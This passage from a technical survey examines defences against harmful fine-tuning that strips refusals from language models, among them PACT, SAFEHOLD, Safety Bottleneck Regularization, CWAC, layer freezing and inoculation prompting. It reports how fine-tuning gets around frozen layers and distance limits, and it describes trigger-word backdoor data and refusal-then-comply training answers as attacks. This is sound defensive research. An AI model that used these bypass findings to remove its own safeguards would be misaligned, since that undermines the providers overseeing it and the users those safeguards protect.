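Wang and colleagues' own method, PACT, appeared in March 2026. It constrains particular tokens wherever they occur in the answer. The provider finds these tokens by having the safety-trained model answer harmful questions and comparing its probabilities, token by token, with those of the base model. PACT keeps the 50 tokens whose probability safety training raised most on average, including "I", "cannot", "but" and "assistant".

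As a check, Wang and colleagues raised the scores of these 50 tokens in the base Qwen model, and the attack success rate fell from 33.5% to 0.5%. Raising the scores of 50 random tokens had almost no effect.

During fine-tuning, PACT adds a KL penalty with $\lambda = 3$ that covers only the listed tokens and gives more weight to those that safety training changed most. The 2024 findings imply a problem with this penalty. If the user's example is harmful, the original model predicts the next token from a context that already includes the start of a compliant answer, and by then it is no longer likely to refuse. Its predictions are therefore a poor guide to safe behaviour on harmful examples, where the provider needs them.

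PACT therefore runs the original model a second time on only the answer so far, without the user's prompt, and mixes the two sets of predictions. The predictions made without the prompt get more weight when the model being trained spreads its probability over many safety tokens, which Wang and colleagues treat as a sign that it is unsure how to refuse. Near the start of the answer, this weight stays between about 0.27 and 0.73, so both sets of predictions always count. It shrinks later in the answer.

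Wang and colleagues added the parts one at a time while training Qwen to sort news articles, with 10% harmful data:

| Penalty | Attack success rate on HarmBench | Fine-tuning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 89.9% |
| KL over the whole vocabulary | 73.0% | 89.3% |
| KL over safety tokens only | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| + more weight on important tokens | 51.5% | 89.2% |
| + hidden-prompt reference | 10.5% | 88.7% |
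| + less of it later in the answer (full PACT) | 13.5% | 89.1% |

The plain KL penalty was weak here, and narrowing it to 50 tokens barely helped. Repairing the reference gave the largest gain, which suggests that the original model's input matters more than the choice of tokens. On the maths data, PACT left the HarmBench rate at 29.5% for Qwen, 14.5% for Gemma-2-9B and zero for Llama-3.1-8B, with accuracy close to or above that of ordinary fine-tuning. These tests used at most 10% harmful data.

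### SAFEHOLD: refusals throughout a coding job

SAFEHOLD avoids the problem of contaminated examples by measuring drift on prompts that the provider chooses. Tian, Li and colleagues published it for models that write code in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (November 2026). They had noticed that protecting the opening of an answer isn't enough. After harmful fine-tuning, a Qwen coding model was still at least 90% likely to start its answer with a refusal on 32 of their test requests, but it went on to produce harmful content for 22 of those.

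The provider prepares eight harmful prompts, or probes, and one standard refusal of two sentences. Before training, it switches the adapter off and stores the original model's distribution over the first token of its answer to each probe. Every update then minimises the sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{user}} + 0.6\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{first}} + 1.0\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}}$$

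$\mathcal{L}_{\text{first}}$ is the average KL divergence between the current and stored first-token distributions. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}}$ is the ordinary cross-entropy on the whole refusal. The provider computes the stored distributions only once because the probes never change.

Tian and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 300 harmful examples for 600 updates and averaged the attack success rate over three sets of requests for malicious code. Undefended models complied with 95.1% of requests and SAFEHOLD models with 23.1%. The rate was 71.9% with the first-token term alone and 43.3% with the refusal term alone. Lisa, the best of the five competing defences they tested, had a rate of 47.4%.

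These models had complied with 52.0% of the requests before fine-tuning, so SAFEHOLD added refusals instead of just preserving them. This is not very surprising, because each update combined one user example with all eight probes, which in practice is close to mixing in safety data at a very high rate. SAFEHOLD didn't make the models overcautious, as they refused only 2.7% of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Their scores on a standard coding test also rose. But the main tests used wholly harmful data, which gave the models no legitimate task to learn, so they provide little evidence about fine-tuning accuracy.

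### Constraining the weights

Limits on the weights are older than limits on the outputs and often take less compute, because they don't require a reference run. The simplest is a proximal term like Lisa's, $\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert \Delta\theta \rVert^2$, except that $\Delta\theta$ is always measured from the original weights. Distance is a crude guide to behaviour because, depending on its direction, a small change may remove refusals and a large one may change nothing important. The next section describes a stress test of such limits.

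In *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, Das, Borah and colleagues (2025) introduce AlignGuard-LoRA, which penalises weight changes more in some directions than in others. It uses the Fisher information matrix $F = \mathbb{E}[\nabla L\, \nabla L^\top]$, which measures how sensitive the loss is to a change in each direction. The provider splits the LoRA update into a part $\Delta W_A$ along the most sensitive directions and a remainder $\Delta W_T$, and adds the penalty $\lambda_A \lVert F^{1/2} \Delta W_A \rVert^2$. In their two-dimensional example, $F$ is 9 along one axis and 1 along the other, so $\lVert F^{1/2} \Delta W_A \rVert^2 = 9\Delta_1^2 + \Delta_2^2$. A step of 0.1 adds 0.09 to this sum in the first direction and 0.01 in the second. Further terms stabilise $\Delta W_T$ and penalise overlap between the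 two parts.

Das and colleagues report up to 50% less loss of safety than with ordinary LoRA. Oddly, they define $L$ as the loss on the user's task, which identifies the directions that matter to the task, and these are not necessarily the ones that matter to refusals. They defend this choice empirically, reporting that even small updates along the most sensitive directions markedly reduced refusals.

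SaLoRA, another method from 2025, builds the restriction into the adapter. The provider computes a fixed matrix from safety data beforehand, and this matrix keeps the update out of the protected directions. Such methods can give uneven results. Safe LoRA, for example, projects the update onto directions that separate a safety-trained model from its base model. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it held Llama-3.1-8B to 9.0% on HarmBench after training on maths, but Qwen reached 95.0% after training on film reviews, the same as with ordinary fine-tuning.

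A blunter method is to freeze some of the weights. SPPFT, also from 2025, finds a run of middle layers that help the model tell malicious requests from ordinary ones and leaves them out of training. A gentler variant gives fragile modules a smaller learning rate. They then change more slowly, but a module trained at a tenth of the usual rate can still change about as much in ten times as many steps.

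### Other routes to the same damage

The objection to all of these defences is that training can reach the same result by changing the weights left free. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, froze the neurons most important to safety in Llama2-7B-chat and fine-tuned the rest on 100 examples from Alpaca. The attack success rate was 94% with 48% of the weights frozen, the same as with none frozen, and was still 89% with 67% frozen. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the old safety mechanism.

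*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that freezing some layers can move the damage to others. The researchers ran the original model alongside a version broken by harmful fine-tuning, and at every step copied one layer's activations from the original into the broken model. In Llama-3.1-8B, this restored refusals when they copied layer 15 or a little deeper, which suggested protecting the layers up to that point. They froze layers 0 to 17 of the model's 32 and repeated the attack with 100 harmful examples. The refusal rate still fell from over 92% to at most 1%, and copying now restored refusals only at layer 27 or 28. Five other models also lost almost all their refusals under attack, even with the layers identified this way frozen.

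Freezing the layers published for SPPFT did no better. Four models that had refused more than 92% of harmful requests refused only 0% to 19% after fine-tuning, and freezing the same number of layers elsewhere in the model worked about as well. SPPFT was originally tested on ordinary instructions or data with a hidden trigger phrase, which are easier to defend against.

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) disputes the premise behind protected subspaces, that the directions responsible for safety are separate from other directions. If they overlap with the directions a model needs for useful work, a provider must either accept worse performance on the user's task or leave some of the safety directions unprotected.

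Freezing can still help when harmful data is included by accident. When 5% of a 100-example dataset was harmful, the frozen Llama model learned its task and still refused between 74% and 92% of harmful requests. When 15% was harmful, it refused at most 14%. Even where freezing didn't restore refusals, it made the models' answers less harmful. Llama Guard marked fewer answers unsafe in all six models, and many of the answers it passed included legal or ethical warnings. Searching only for refusal phrases would miss this benefit.

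Choosing more carefully which weights to freeze may also help. *What Should We Freeze?* (2026) points out that a neuron with fixed weights can still behave differently, because changes elsewhere reach it through the residual stream, the running total of activations that all layers share. It proposes measuring how much each weight's update disturbs the model and freezing the weights whose updates disturb it most. Penalties on outputs have a more basic advantage, because they detect a change in behaviour whichever weights caused it, as long as the change appears on the prompts used to compute the penalty.

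### Setting the strength of the penalty

No single value of $\lambda$ suits every method. PACT's $\lambda$ of 3 applies to 50 tokens and SAFEHOLD's $\lambda$ of 0.6 applies to one position in the answer, so the two values aren't comparable. A provider has to search for a suitable value, starting with no penalty and then trying values a factor of ten apart, such as 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. For each value, it should record the attack success rate on new harmful requests, the accuracy on the user's task, and the KL divergence from the original model on both harmful and task prompts.

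When $\lambda$ is too low, the attack success rate stays close to that of a run without the penalty, and the model assigns less probability to the opening words of refusals as training continues. Qi and colleagues saw this when they set $\beta$ to 0.1 for every token and fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples still raised the attack success rate to 86.2%.

When $\lambda$ is too high, the task loss stops falling early and accuracy stays near its starting value or drops below it. With $\beta = 2$ for every token, the same harmful data produced an attack success rate of only 0.5%, but a model trained on school maths scored 2.1%, compared with 25.5% before fine-tuning. Unusual tasks are affected first, because the original model assigns low probability to the right answers. A later section gives measurements.

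A stronger penalty doesn't always make a model safer. With only SAFEHOLD's first-token term, Llama-3.1-8B had an attack success rate of 76.7% at a weight of 0.6, 47.2% at 1.5 and 92.4% at 3.0. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the variation may be due to chance. A provider who sees this pattern should repeat the run and then consider applying the penalty to more tokens or other prompts before raising $\lambda$ further.

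The penalty can also change during training. Yanagisawa and colleagues hold $\lambda$ at 1 for the first of three epochs and then reduce it steadily to zero. They were studying subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from another model's outputs even when those outputs seem unrelated to the traits. In one experiment, they trained a small Qwen model on maths solutions written in French and checked whether it began answering English questions in French. Before training, the model solved 29.3% of the maths problems, and their language detector marked 5.5% of its answers as French.

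| KL penalty | Answers in French (average over training) | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| Constant | 4.3% | 38.2% |
| First epoch only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| Full for one epoch, then falling to zero | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| Rising from zero | 4.3% | 41.2% |
| Last epoch only | 39.1% | 42.0% |

An early penalty prevented nearly all the French and reduced accuracy much less than a constant one did. This fits the finding that most of the damage to refusals happens in the first few steps. But Yanagisawa and colleagues didn't test refusals, and French was a side effect of their data, whereas a harmful example directly trains the model to comply. Such examples continue to do this after the penalty has gone, so a provider who uses a decaying schedule on data it doesn't trust should keep some penalty until the last step.

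## Penalising changes in the model's internal features

A provider can penalise changes in the model's internal features as well as changes in its final predictions. Huang and colleagues found that the features drift further as the share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data rises, so limiting this drift might preserve refusals. How well that works depends heavily on which features the provider measures and on which prompts.

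### LDIFS

The usual starting point is LDIFS, short for $\ell_2$ distance in feature space, a method from image recognition research. In *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) studied CLIP, a model trained to match 400 million images with their captions. After further training on one kind of image, such as photographs of house numbers, CLIP became worse at recognising others, such as traffic signs or textures. They designed LDIFS to reduce this forgetting and did not test its effect on refusals.

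For each training example $x_i$, LDIFS compares the features of the model in training with those of the original model and adds the squared distance to the task loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda \, \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \Phi_\theta(x_i) - \Phi_{\theta_0}(x_i) \rVert_2^2$$

$\Phi(x)$ is a vector that joins the features of five layers, spaced evenly through the network, at every position in the input. Mukhoti and colleagues first scale each layer's part to length 1 so that layers with large activations don't dominate the sum.

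Suppose the provider measures only two layers, with two activations each. On one example, the first layer gives $(3, 4)$ in the original model and $(4, 3)$ after some training. Scaled to length 1, these become $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$, and the squared distance between them is $0.2^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.08$. The second layer gives $(0, 2)$ before and $(0, 5)$ after. Both scale to $(0, 1)$, so this layer adds nothing to the penalty, because the scaled distance depends only on the direction of the features. With $\lambda = 10$, the value Mukhoti and colleagues use, the penalty is 0.8. If the same change lowered the task loss from 1.5 to 0.9, the total loss would still rise from 1.5 to 1.7, so the penalty would discourage the change.

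The original features never change, so the provider can compute them once and store them, but this takes a lot of space for a language model. Five layers of 4,096 activations per token come to about 10 million numbers, or 20 MB, for a 500-token example, so 10,000 examples need about 200 GB. With LoRA, it is usually easier to recompute the original features by running each example a second time with the adapter off, as is done for a KL penalty.

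The survey by Huang and colleagues describes LDIFS as a KL regulariser, but the original method involves no probability distributions. LDIFS also penalises internal changes that a KL penalty would ignore because they do not alter the model's predictions on the measured data.

The method worked well for vision models. Mukhoti and colleagues measured forgetting by training a simple classifier on CLIP's features for each of several other image datasets, before and after fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning on house numbers lowered accuracy on the other datasets by an average of 11.1 points. A penalty on weight distance reduced the drop to 2.8 points, and LDIFS reduced it to 0.7. Accuracy on the house numbers stayed between 96.5% and 97.3% in all three cases.

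### Choosing what to measure

The choice of inputs for the penalty probably matters most. LDIFS measures feature distance on the user's own training data. In the vision experiments, a penalty computed only on satellite photographs also kept CLIP's features close to the originals on traffic signs and everyday objects. Mukhoti and colleagues concluded that the fine-tuning data alone can be enough.

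That assumption is risky for refusals, as it is with a KL penalty, because film reviews may never activate the parts of a model that recognise a harmful request. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) adapted LDIFS to language models, measuring features on the user's data at every fifth layer and every token position. This had almost no effect on emergent misalignment. If the user's data is itself harmful, the method also shares a problem with PACT, because the original model's features while it reads a compliant answer are a poor guide to how it refuses.

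The provider can instead measure distance on harmful prompts it chooses, as SAFEHOLD does for outputs. These prompts activate the refusal mechanism directly, and the features on the user's task can still change freely. But the provider has to run the extra prompts at every step, and the protection extends to other harmful requests only if the model processes them in much the same way.

The choice of token positions also matters. The features at the last token of the prompt determine the first token of the answer, so a penalty there most directly affects how the answer begins. Averaging the penalty over every position covers more of the text but can dilute a change at the start of the answer. In a 500-token example, a squared distance of 1 at the first token of the answer adds only 0.002 to the average.

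Mukhoti and colleagues found that LDIFS did much worse when it used features from the last layer alone. Tests on refusals, described below, suggest the opposite.

The strength $\lambda$ has no standard value, because the size of the penalty depends on the number of layers and on whether the method scales them. Mukhoti and colleagues tried seven values from 0.01 to 100 and kept the one with the best accuracy on held-out examples of the user's task. A provider who wants to preserve refusals can't choose $\lambda$ this way, since a value too weak to preserve them may give equally good task accuracy.

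A feature penalty also preserves the original model's faults. If the model answered some kind of harmful request before fine-tuning, holding its features in place will keep it answering such requests. Matching features example by example may also restrict the model more than necessary. *Proxy-FDA*, a 2025 paper on vision models, makes this objection and proposes aligning the distribution of features instead, because the model's knowledge also lies in which examples have similar features.

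### Stress tests at a steady distance

In *Safety Anchor* (May 2026), Lu, Sha and colleagues tested whether a model that stays close to its original features or weights also stays safe. They fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B with LoRA on 500 harmful examples from BeaverTails for 600 steps, about 38 passes through the data.

One run penalised changes in the features of all layers, with a strength of 0.5. Between steps 120 and 480, the average drift stayed near 35, but the harmful score rose from 12 to 59. Another run penalised distance from the original weights, with a strength of 0.01. Between steps 60 and 600, that distance barely changed, from 0.90 to 0.88, but the harmful score rose from 8 to 73.

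They also trained a model on 500 film reviews with no penalty at all, and it moved further on both measures. Its weight distance exceeded 2. This is bad news for anyone hoping to find a safe limit on total distance. If learning to comply with harmful requests takes a weight distance below 1 and learning an ordinary task takes more than 2, a limit tight enough to prevent the first would obstruct the second. (The film-review model may not have needed to move as far as it did, since nothing discouraged it.)

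The result also weakens the case for drift as the cause of lost refusals, because the harmful score rose without any increase in drift.

### Whether redundancy explains the failures

Lu and colleagues attribute the penalty's failure to redundancy in large models. Many settings of a model's weights produce the same behaviour, so training can find one that keeps the penalty low and still lowers the loss on harmful examples.

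Their main evidence is a further experiment without a defence. They restricted each weight update to the form $\Delta W = b\,a^\top$, where $a$ is a frozen random vector and $b$ is a trained vector, and repeated the harmful fine-tuning with eight random choices of $a$. The harmful score passed 65 every time, and any two of the updates were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.01 in absolute value. Lu and colleagues conclude that harmful directions are everywhere in the space of weights, so if a defence blocks some of them, fine-tuning can still use the others.

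The right angles are less informative than they look, because the design guarantees them. For two such updates,

$$\cos(\Delta W_1, \Delta W_2) = \cos(b_1, b_2)\,\cos(a_1, a_2)$$

and two random vectors with thousands of entries are nearly perpendicular, so the second factor is close to zero whatever training does to $b$. The eight runs could even have learned the same $b$. In that case all eight updates would push the layer's output in the same direction, and a defence that looked at outputs or features could treat them as one attack. The restriction was also looser than "rank 1" suggests. If Lu and colleagues adapted every linear layer, as in their other experiments, each run still had about 1.4 million numbers to train.

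Lu and colleagues also prove that a random $a$ almost always allows some small step that lowers the harmful loss. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee training will reach a harmful model, so they rely on the eight runs to show that.

The stress test results can be explained without much redundancy. A model can keep changing while its distance stays steady. For example, the points $(35, 0)$ and $(0, 35)$ are both 35 from the origin but nearly 50 from each other. The weight penalty was also very mild. At a distance of 0.9 and a strength of 0.01, it added less than 0.01 to the loss, so it put little pressure on training to give up harmful behaviour for a smaller distance.

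The experiments support a narrower claim than the one Lu and colleagues make. They show that the total amount of drift is a poor measure of safety and that blocking a few directions of weight change is not enough, but not that every limit on features fails. If the final features on a harmful prompt and the output layer both stayed exactly the same, the model's next-token predictions for that prompt couldn't change, and Lu and colleagues' own remedy relies on this.

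### Safety Bottleneck Regularization

A language model scores each possible next token $t$ by multiplying its final hidden state $h$, the feature vector that comes out of the last layer, by a fixed vector for that token:

$$\text{score}(t) = h^\top w_t$$

Whatever happens in earlier layers can affect the next token only through $h$. Lu and colleagues call this a bottleneck, and their method, Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR), applies the penalty there and nowhere else. The provider proceeds as follows:

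1. Choose a few harmful prompts $x'_1, \dots, x'_K$, the anchors. They need no written answers.
2. Before fine-tuning, run the safety-trained model on each anchor and store the final hidden state at the last token of the prompt, $h_{\theta_0}(x'_k)$.
3. For each batch of the user's data, compute the task loss as usual. Then run the current model on all the anchors and compute its final hidden states in the same place.
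4. Update the weights to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert h_\theta(x'_k) - h_{\theta_0}(x'_k) \rVert_2^2$$

Storage is trivial, because eight anchors for an 8B Llama model come to about 33,000 numbers.

The main tests used Llama3.1-8B, LoRA of rank 16, a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and 20 epochs. Each dataset had 1,000 examples (700 for general instructions), 10% of them harmful. Lu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 50 and drew eight anchors at random from a pool of 24. They measured the harmful score on 1,000 requests that appeared in neither the training data nor the anchors.

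| Task | Harmful score, undefended → SBR | Fine-tuning accuracy, undefended → SBR |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 67.8 → 5.8 | 94.6% → 94.2% |
| News topics | 69.7 → 5.1 | 91.0% → 90.1% |
| School maths | 71.1 → 5.6 | 82.8% → 82.6% |
| General instructions (win rate) | 74.2 → 6.2 | 43.9% → 45.8% |
| Average | 70.70 → 5.68 | 78.1% → 78.2% |

On the same average, the harmful score was 52.5 with Lisa, 25.1 with Qi and colleagues' constrained loss on the first few tokens, and 62.5 with Vaccine, which strengthens a model before the user's data arrives and is covered in a later section. SBR also remained effective when Lu and colleagues extended training to 50 epochs and when they raised the harmful ratio to 30%. At that ratio, the harmful score was 7.3 for Llama, 6.2 for Qwen2.5-7B and 10.3 for Gemma1.1-7B. They didn't test mostly harmful data in this comparison.

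The method works across a wide range of penalty strengths. On film reviews, a $\lambda$ of 5 was too weak, while values from 10 to 100 gave low harmful scores with little effect on accuracy. At 200, the harmful score was 4.1, but accuracy fell to 92.9%.

Lu and colleagues also moved the penalty to other layers. The harmful score declined gradually from 76.8 with the penalty at layer 2 of 32 to 55.9 at layer 30, then dropped to 5.8 at layer 32. This is better evidence for redundancy than the random directions, because only the position of the penalty changed. Leaving just the last two layers unconstrained was enough to undo most of the protection, much as the damage moved to later layers when Lee and colleagues froze the earlier ones.

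It also reverses the finding for LDIFS, where using the last layer alone worked badly. The difference may come from the inputs. On a harmful prompt, only the final features determine the next token, so a provider who can measure features on harmful prompts may need only the final ones. Mukhoti and colleagues measured features on satellite photographs but wanted to protect the model's performance on everything else. Keeping the final features unchanged on one kind of image gives little indication of how the earlier layers will process another.

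### What eight anchors can cover

Surprisingly, eight prompts protect against 1,000 others, and even one was enough. With film reviews as the task, a single random anchor cut the harmful score from 67.8 to about 6. Lu and colleagues chose eight because it gave the highest accuracy and made training only 7% longer. Using 16 or more made training 18% to 39% longer for no clear gain.

A single anchor worked here, although the redundancy argument implies it shouldn't have. Rank-16 LoRA on every linear layer of this model trains about 42 million numbers, and one anchor fixes a vector of only 4,096, so training should easily have matched that vector while learning to comply with every other request. The result suggests that the number of free weights is a poor predictor of whether a constraint will hold. That seems to depend instead on whether the model handles other harmful requests through the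 same mechanism as the anchor.

Lu and colleagues provide some direct evidence for a shared mechanism. They took one anchor about making a bomb and measured how far its final hidden state lay from those of 100 other harmful requests and 100 film reviews. The average distance was about 2.5 for the harmful requests and 6.8 for the reviews. But the harmful requests were mostly short questions, unlike the reviews, so format may explain part of the gap. Harmless questions that sound dangerous would make a better comparison, since they may lie much closer to the anchor. Lu and colleagues do not report testing whether SBR makes models refuse such questions.

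A test with a hidden trigger is more convincing, because the model could satisfy the anchors perfectly and still give harmful answers to triggered requests. Half of the harmful training requests were paired with refusals. The other half contained a trigger word, which appeared in none of the anchors, and were paired with harmful answers. Without a defence, the harmful score was 3.2 on ordinary harmful requests and 65.7 on triggered ones. With SBR, the scores were 1.8 and 4.7. The protection evidently extended to requests that differed from the anchors at least by a trigger word.

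It is unclear how well SBR protects against kinds of harm beyond those tested. The anchors are short, openly harmful questions in English, on subjects such as explosives, poison, money laundering and hacking, and the test requests are mostly of the same kind. The experiments didn't test harmful requests in other languages or buried in long documents, or harm that appears in reply to innocent questions, as in emergent misalignment. SBR also can't make a model refuse requests that the original model would have answered, and Lu and colleagues say that it doesn't protect against jailbreaks, which use clever prompts instead of retraining. A provider who adopts SBR should probably choose anchors from every prohibited category, since this takes little extra effort, even though random anchors did well in these tests.

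The anchors also apply only at the end of the prompt. The final hidden state there determines the first token of the answer and has no direct effect on the rest. SAFEHOLD's first-token term applies at the same position, and it gave only limited protection when Tian and colleagues used it alone. Their test was harder because all the training data was harmful, and matching 4,096 activations may preserve more of the model's computation than matching its predictions for one token. Even so, an attacker could exploit the restriction to one position with training answers that begin with a refusal and then comply, as in attacks that Huang and colleagues describe. Such data would conflict very little with the anchors, and Lu and colleagues didn't test it.

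### Constraining weights and features together

A provider can also combine a feature penalty with a limit on the weights. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, published such a method in April 2026 under the name Coupled Weight and Activation Constraints (CWAC). They start from a single layer that multiplies its input $h$ by a weight matrix $W$. Leaving aside the layer's nonlinear function, small changes in both alter the output by approximately

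$$\Delta y \approx W_0\,\Delta h + \Delta W\,h_0$$

Suppose the matrices are single numbers, with $W_0 = 2$ and $h_0 = 3$, and fine-tuning adds 0.1 to the weight and 0.2 to the input. The change in the input contributes $2 \times 0.2 = 0.4$ and the change in the weight contributes $0.1 \times 3 = 0.3$, for a total of 0.7. The exact change is 0.72, because the formula drops the product of the two small changes, which is 0.02. Freezing the weight would still leave a change of 0.4, and freezing the input would leave 0.3. Peng and colleagues conclude that neither kind of constraint is enough on its own.

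This is true of one layer, but it proves less about a whole model. For the same prompt, a layer's input changes only if weights in earlier layers change, so a method that held all the weights in place would also prevent the features from drifting. The argument against feature penalties is stronger, because a provider can only hold features in place on prompts it has, and changed weights may behave differently on others.

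CWAC's weight constraint applies to the matrix that maps each feed-forward block's hidden activations back to the residual stream. The provider runs the safety-trained model on harmful prompts that it refuses and collects the inputs to this matrix as the columns of $X$. An update $\Delta W$ leaves the matrix's output on those prompts unchanged if $\Delta W X = 0$. To enforce this, the provider finds the eigenvectors of $XX^\top$ with very small eigenvalues, which are the directions in which $X$ has almost no variation. With these eigenvectors as the columns of $\hat U$, the provider forms the projection $\Pi = \hat U \hat U^\top$. Multiplying an update by $\Pi$ removes the part that would change the output on these prompts.

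Suppose the inputs from harmful prompts all lie along the first of two axes. Then $\Pi$ sets the first entry of every update to zero, so $(0.3, 0.4)$ becomes $(0, 0.4)$. On a harmful input of $(5, 0)$, the update's effect falls from 1.5 to 0. On a task input of $(2, 3)$, it falls from 1.8 to 1.2, so $\Pi$ also weakens the update's effect on the user's task whenever the task's inputs share directions with those from harmful prompts.

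Peng and colleagues' algorithm applies the projection to the gradient. A provider using an optimiser such as Adam should instead apply it to the finished update, because Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately and can put back some of what the projection removed.

The feature constraint uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Peng and colleagues trained one on about 100 million tokens, 70% of them from harmful prompts that the model refused. They picked the 100 features most closely tied to refusal and recorded their values on harmful prompts. Each fine-tuning step includes a batch of such prompts and a penalty, with $\lambda = 0.5$, on the squared change in those 100 features. The rest of the activation vector can change freely, which is supposed to interfere less with the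 user's task than penalising changes to the whole vector.

The two constraints are worth using together, though for a slightly different reason than the one in the derivation. The provider computes $\Pi$ once, from the original model's activations. As fine-tuning changes the earlier layers, the inputs to each matrix also change, so the guarantee gradually stops applying. Penalising feature drift slows this process.

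The main tests used no harmful training data. Peng and colleagues trained all the weights of four chat models on 5,000 examples of film reviews, news topics or school maths. Averaged over the tasks, harmful scores fell from 52.5 to 10.8 for Llama-2-7B, from 66.0 to 9.8 for Llama-3-8B, from 64.5 to 24.2 for Mistral-7B and from 42.2 to 10.1 for Gemma-2-9B. Accuracy was almost the same as with ordinary fine-tuning, or slightly higher.

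Without a defence, the harmful scores are strikingly high for harmless data. Fine-tuning on film reviews alone gave Llama-2-7B a score of 59.9, whereas Huang and colleagues saw hardly any effect from the same kind of data. Peng and colleagues trained every weight at twice the learning rate and updated the model after every example, making 15,000 updates over three epochs. Some of their baselines may also have trained badly. Mistral reached 64.5% on medical questions with ordinary fine-tuning and 90.7% with CWAC, and a constraint on training shouldn't produce a gain that large.

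In a separate set of runs, they tested each constraint alone:

| Harmful score (mean of three tasks) | Undefended | Weights only | Features only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2 | 14.5 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.2 | 17.1 | 19.7 | 10.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.8 | 19.2 | 31.9 | 23.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48.7 | 17.0 | 20.0 | 10.1 |

(These means come from the individual task scores, which two of the paper's printed averages don't match.)

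Most of the protection came from the weight constraint. Adding the feature constraint clearly helped on Llama-3 and Gemma but only a little on Llama-2. On Mistral it made the harmful score worse on all three tasks, although average accuracy was four points higher. So the claim that both constraints are necessary doesn't hold for every model, and a provider could reasonably try the projection first. Preparing it takes about 18 minutes for Llama-2-7B, against 6.5 hours for the autoencoder, and the provider does each only once per base model. Fine-tuning then takes less than 10% longer.

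CWAC was weaker against contaminated data. With CWAC, Llama-2-7B's harmful score was 10.5 when 5% of the film-review data was harmful, 20.0 at 10% and 30.8 at 50%. Without a defence, the score at 5% was 72.7. The learning rate mattered even more. At $10^{-4}$, the harmful score reached 68 with CWAC and 80 without it. That learning rate is common for LoRA, but these runs trained all the weights.

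## Choosing a method for a fine-tuning service, and repairing models afterwards

The defences described so far are hard to rank because each paper used its own models, data and learning rates. Kaczér and colleagues compared five approaches under the same conditions: the KL penalty, LDIFS, mixing in safety data, and two methods that deliberately bring out the unwanted behaviour during training. They invented the version of data mixing that they rank first, so the comparison isn't neutral, but they publish results for every setting they tried, which makes their ranking easier to check.

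### How the comparison worked

The tests measured emergent misalignment, so they are only weak evidence about refusals. Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its 32B version with LoRA for one pass through 5,400 examples. The examples came from one of four datasets: Python code with hidden security flaws, or subtly harmful advice on law, medicine or security.

Each model then answered 24 open-ended questions on other topics. GPT-4o-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and as incoherent if it scored below 50 for coherence. Because incoherent answers never count as misaligned, a defence that made the model incoherent would look safe if judged only by its rate of misaligned answers.

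The models also answered 30 held-out questions from the domain of their training data. Kaczér and colleagues wanted the models to keep giving bad advice on these questions, because they think a defence should stop misalignment from spreading without preventing the model from learning the user's data. A provider may well disagree when the data teaches the model to give bad legal advice.

### Bringing out the bad behaviour during training

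Preventive persona-vector steering adds the unwanted trait to the model's activations while it trains. The provider first asks the original model a set of questions under an "evil" system prompt and again under a "helpful" one. It keeps the questions where both prompts had the intended effect, and averages the activations at one layer over the tokens of each answer. If $h_+(q_i)$ and $h_-(q_i)$ are these averages for question $q_i$, the persona vector is

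$$e = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_+(q_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_-(q_i)$$

During fine-tuning, the provider replaces that layer's activations $h$ with $h + \alpha e$, and removes the addition afterwards. Suppose fitting the bad legal advice requires activations 4 units further in the direction of $e$. In ordinary fine-tuning, the weights change to produce that shift, which then also affects the model's activations on every other topic. If the added vector already supplies the 4 units, training puts little pressure on the weights to produce the shift themselves.

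Inoculation prompting does something similar with a system prompt. The provider gives every training example a prompt that asks for the bad behaviour, then runs the finished model without it. Two groups published the idea under the same name in October 2025. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers in Spanish, written in capital letters. When every example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered in English but still often used capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. In their tests on insecure code, a similar prompt that didn't describe the bad behaviour gave no protection.

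Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found in their *Inoculation Prompting* that an inoculation prompt works better in training if it elicits more of the bad behaviour from the original model. Kaczér and colleagues used the prompt "You are an evil, malicious assistant." *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts often fail to elicit emergent misalignment or the bad advice itself, possibly because the original model rejects harmful requests. Asking the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor" worked better. A provider can try several prompts on the original model before training and keep the one that elicits the most bad behaviour.

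### Selecting safety data by perplexity

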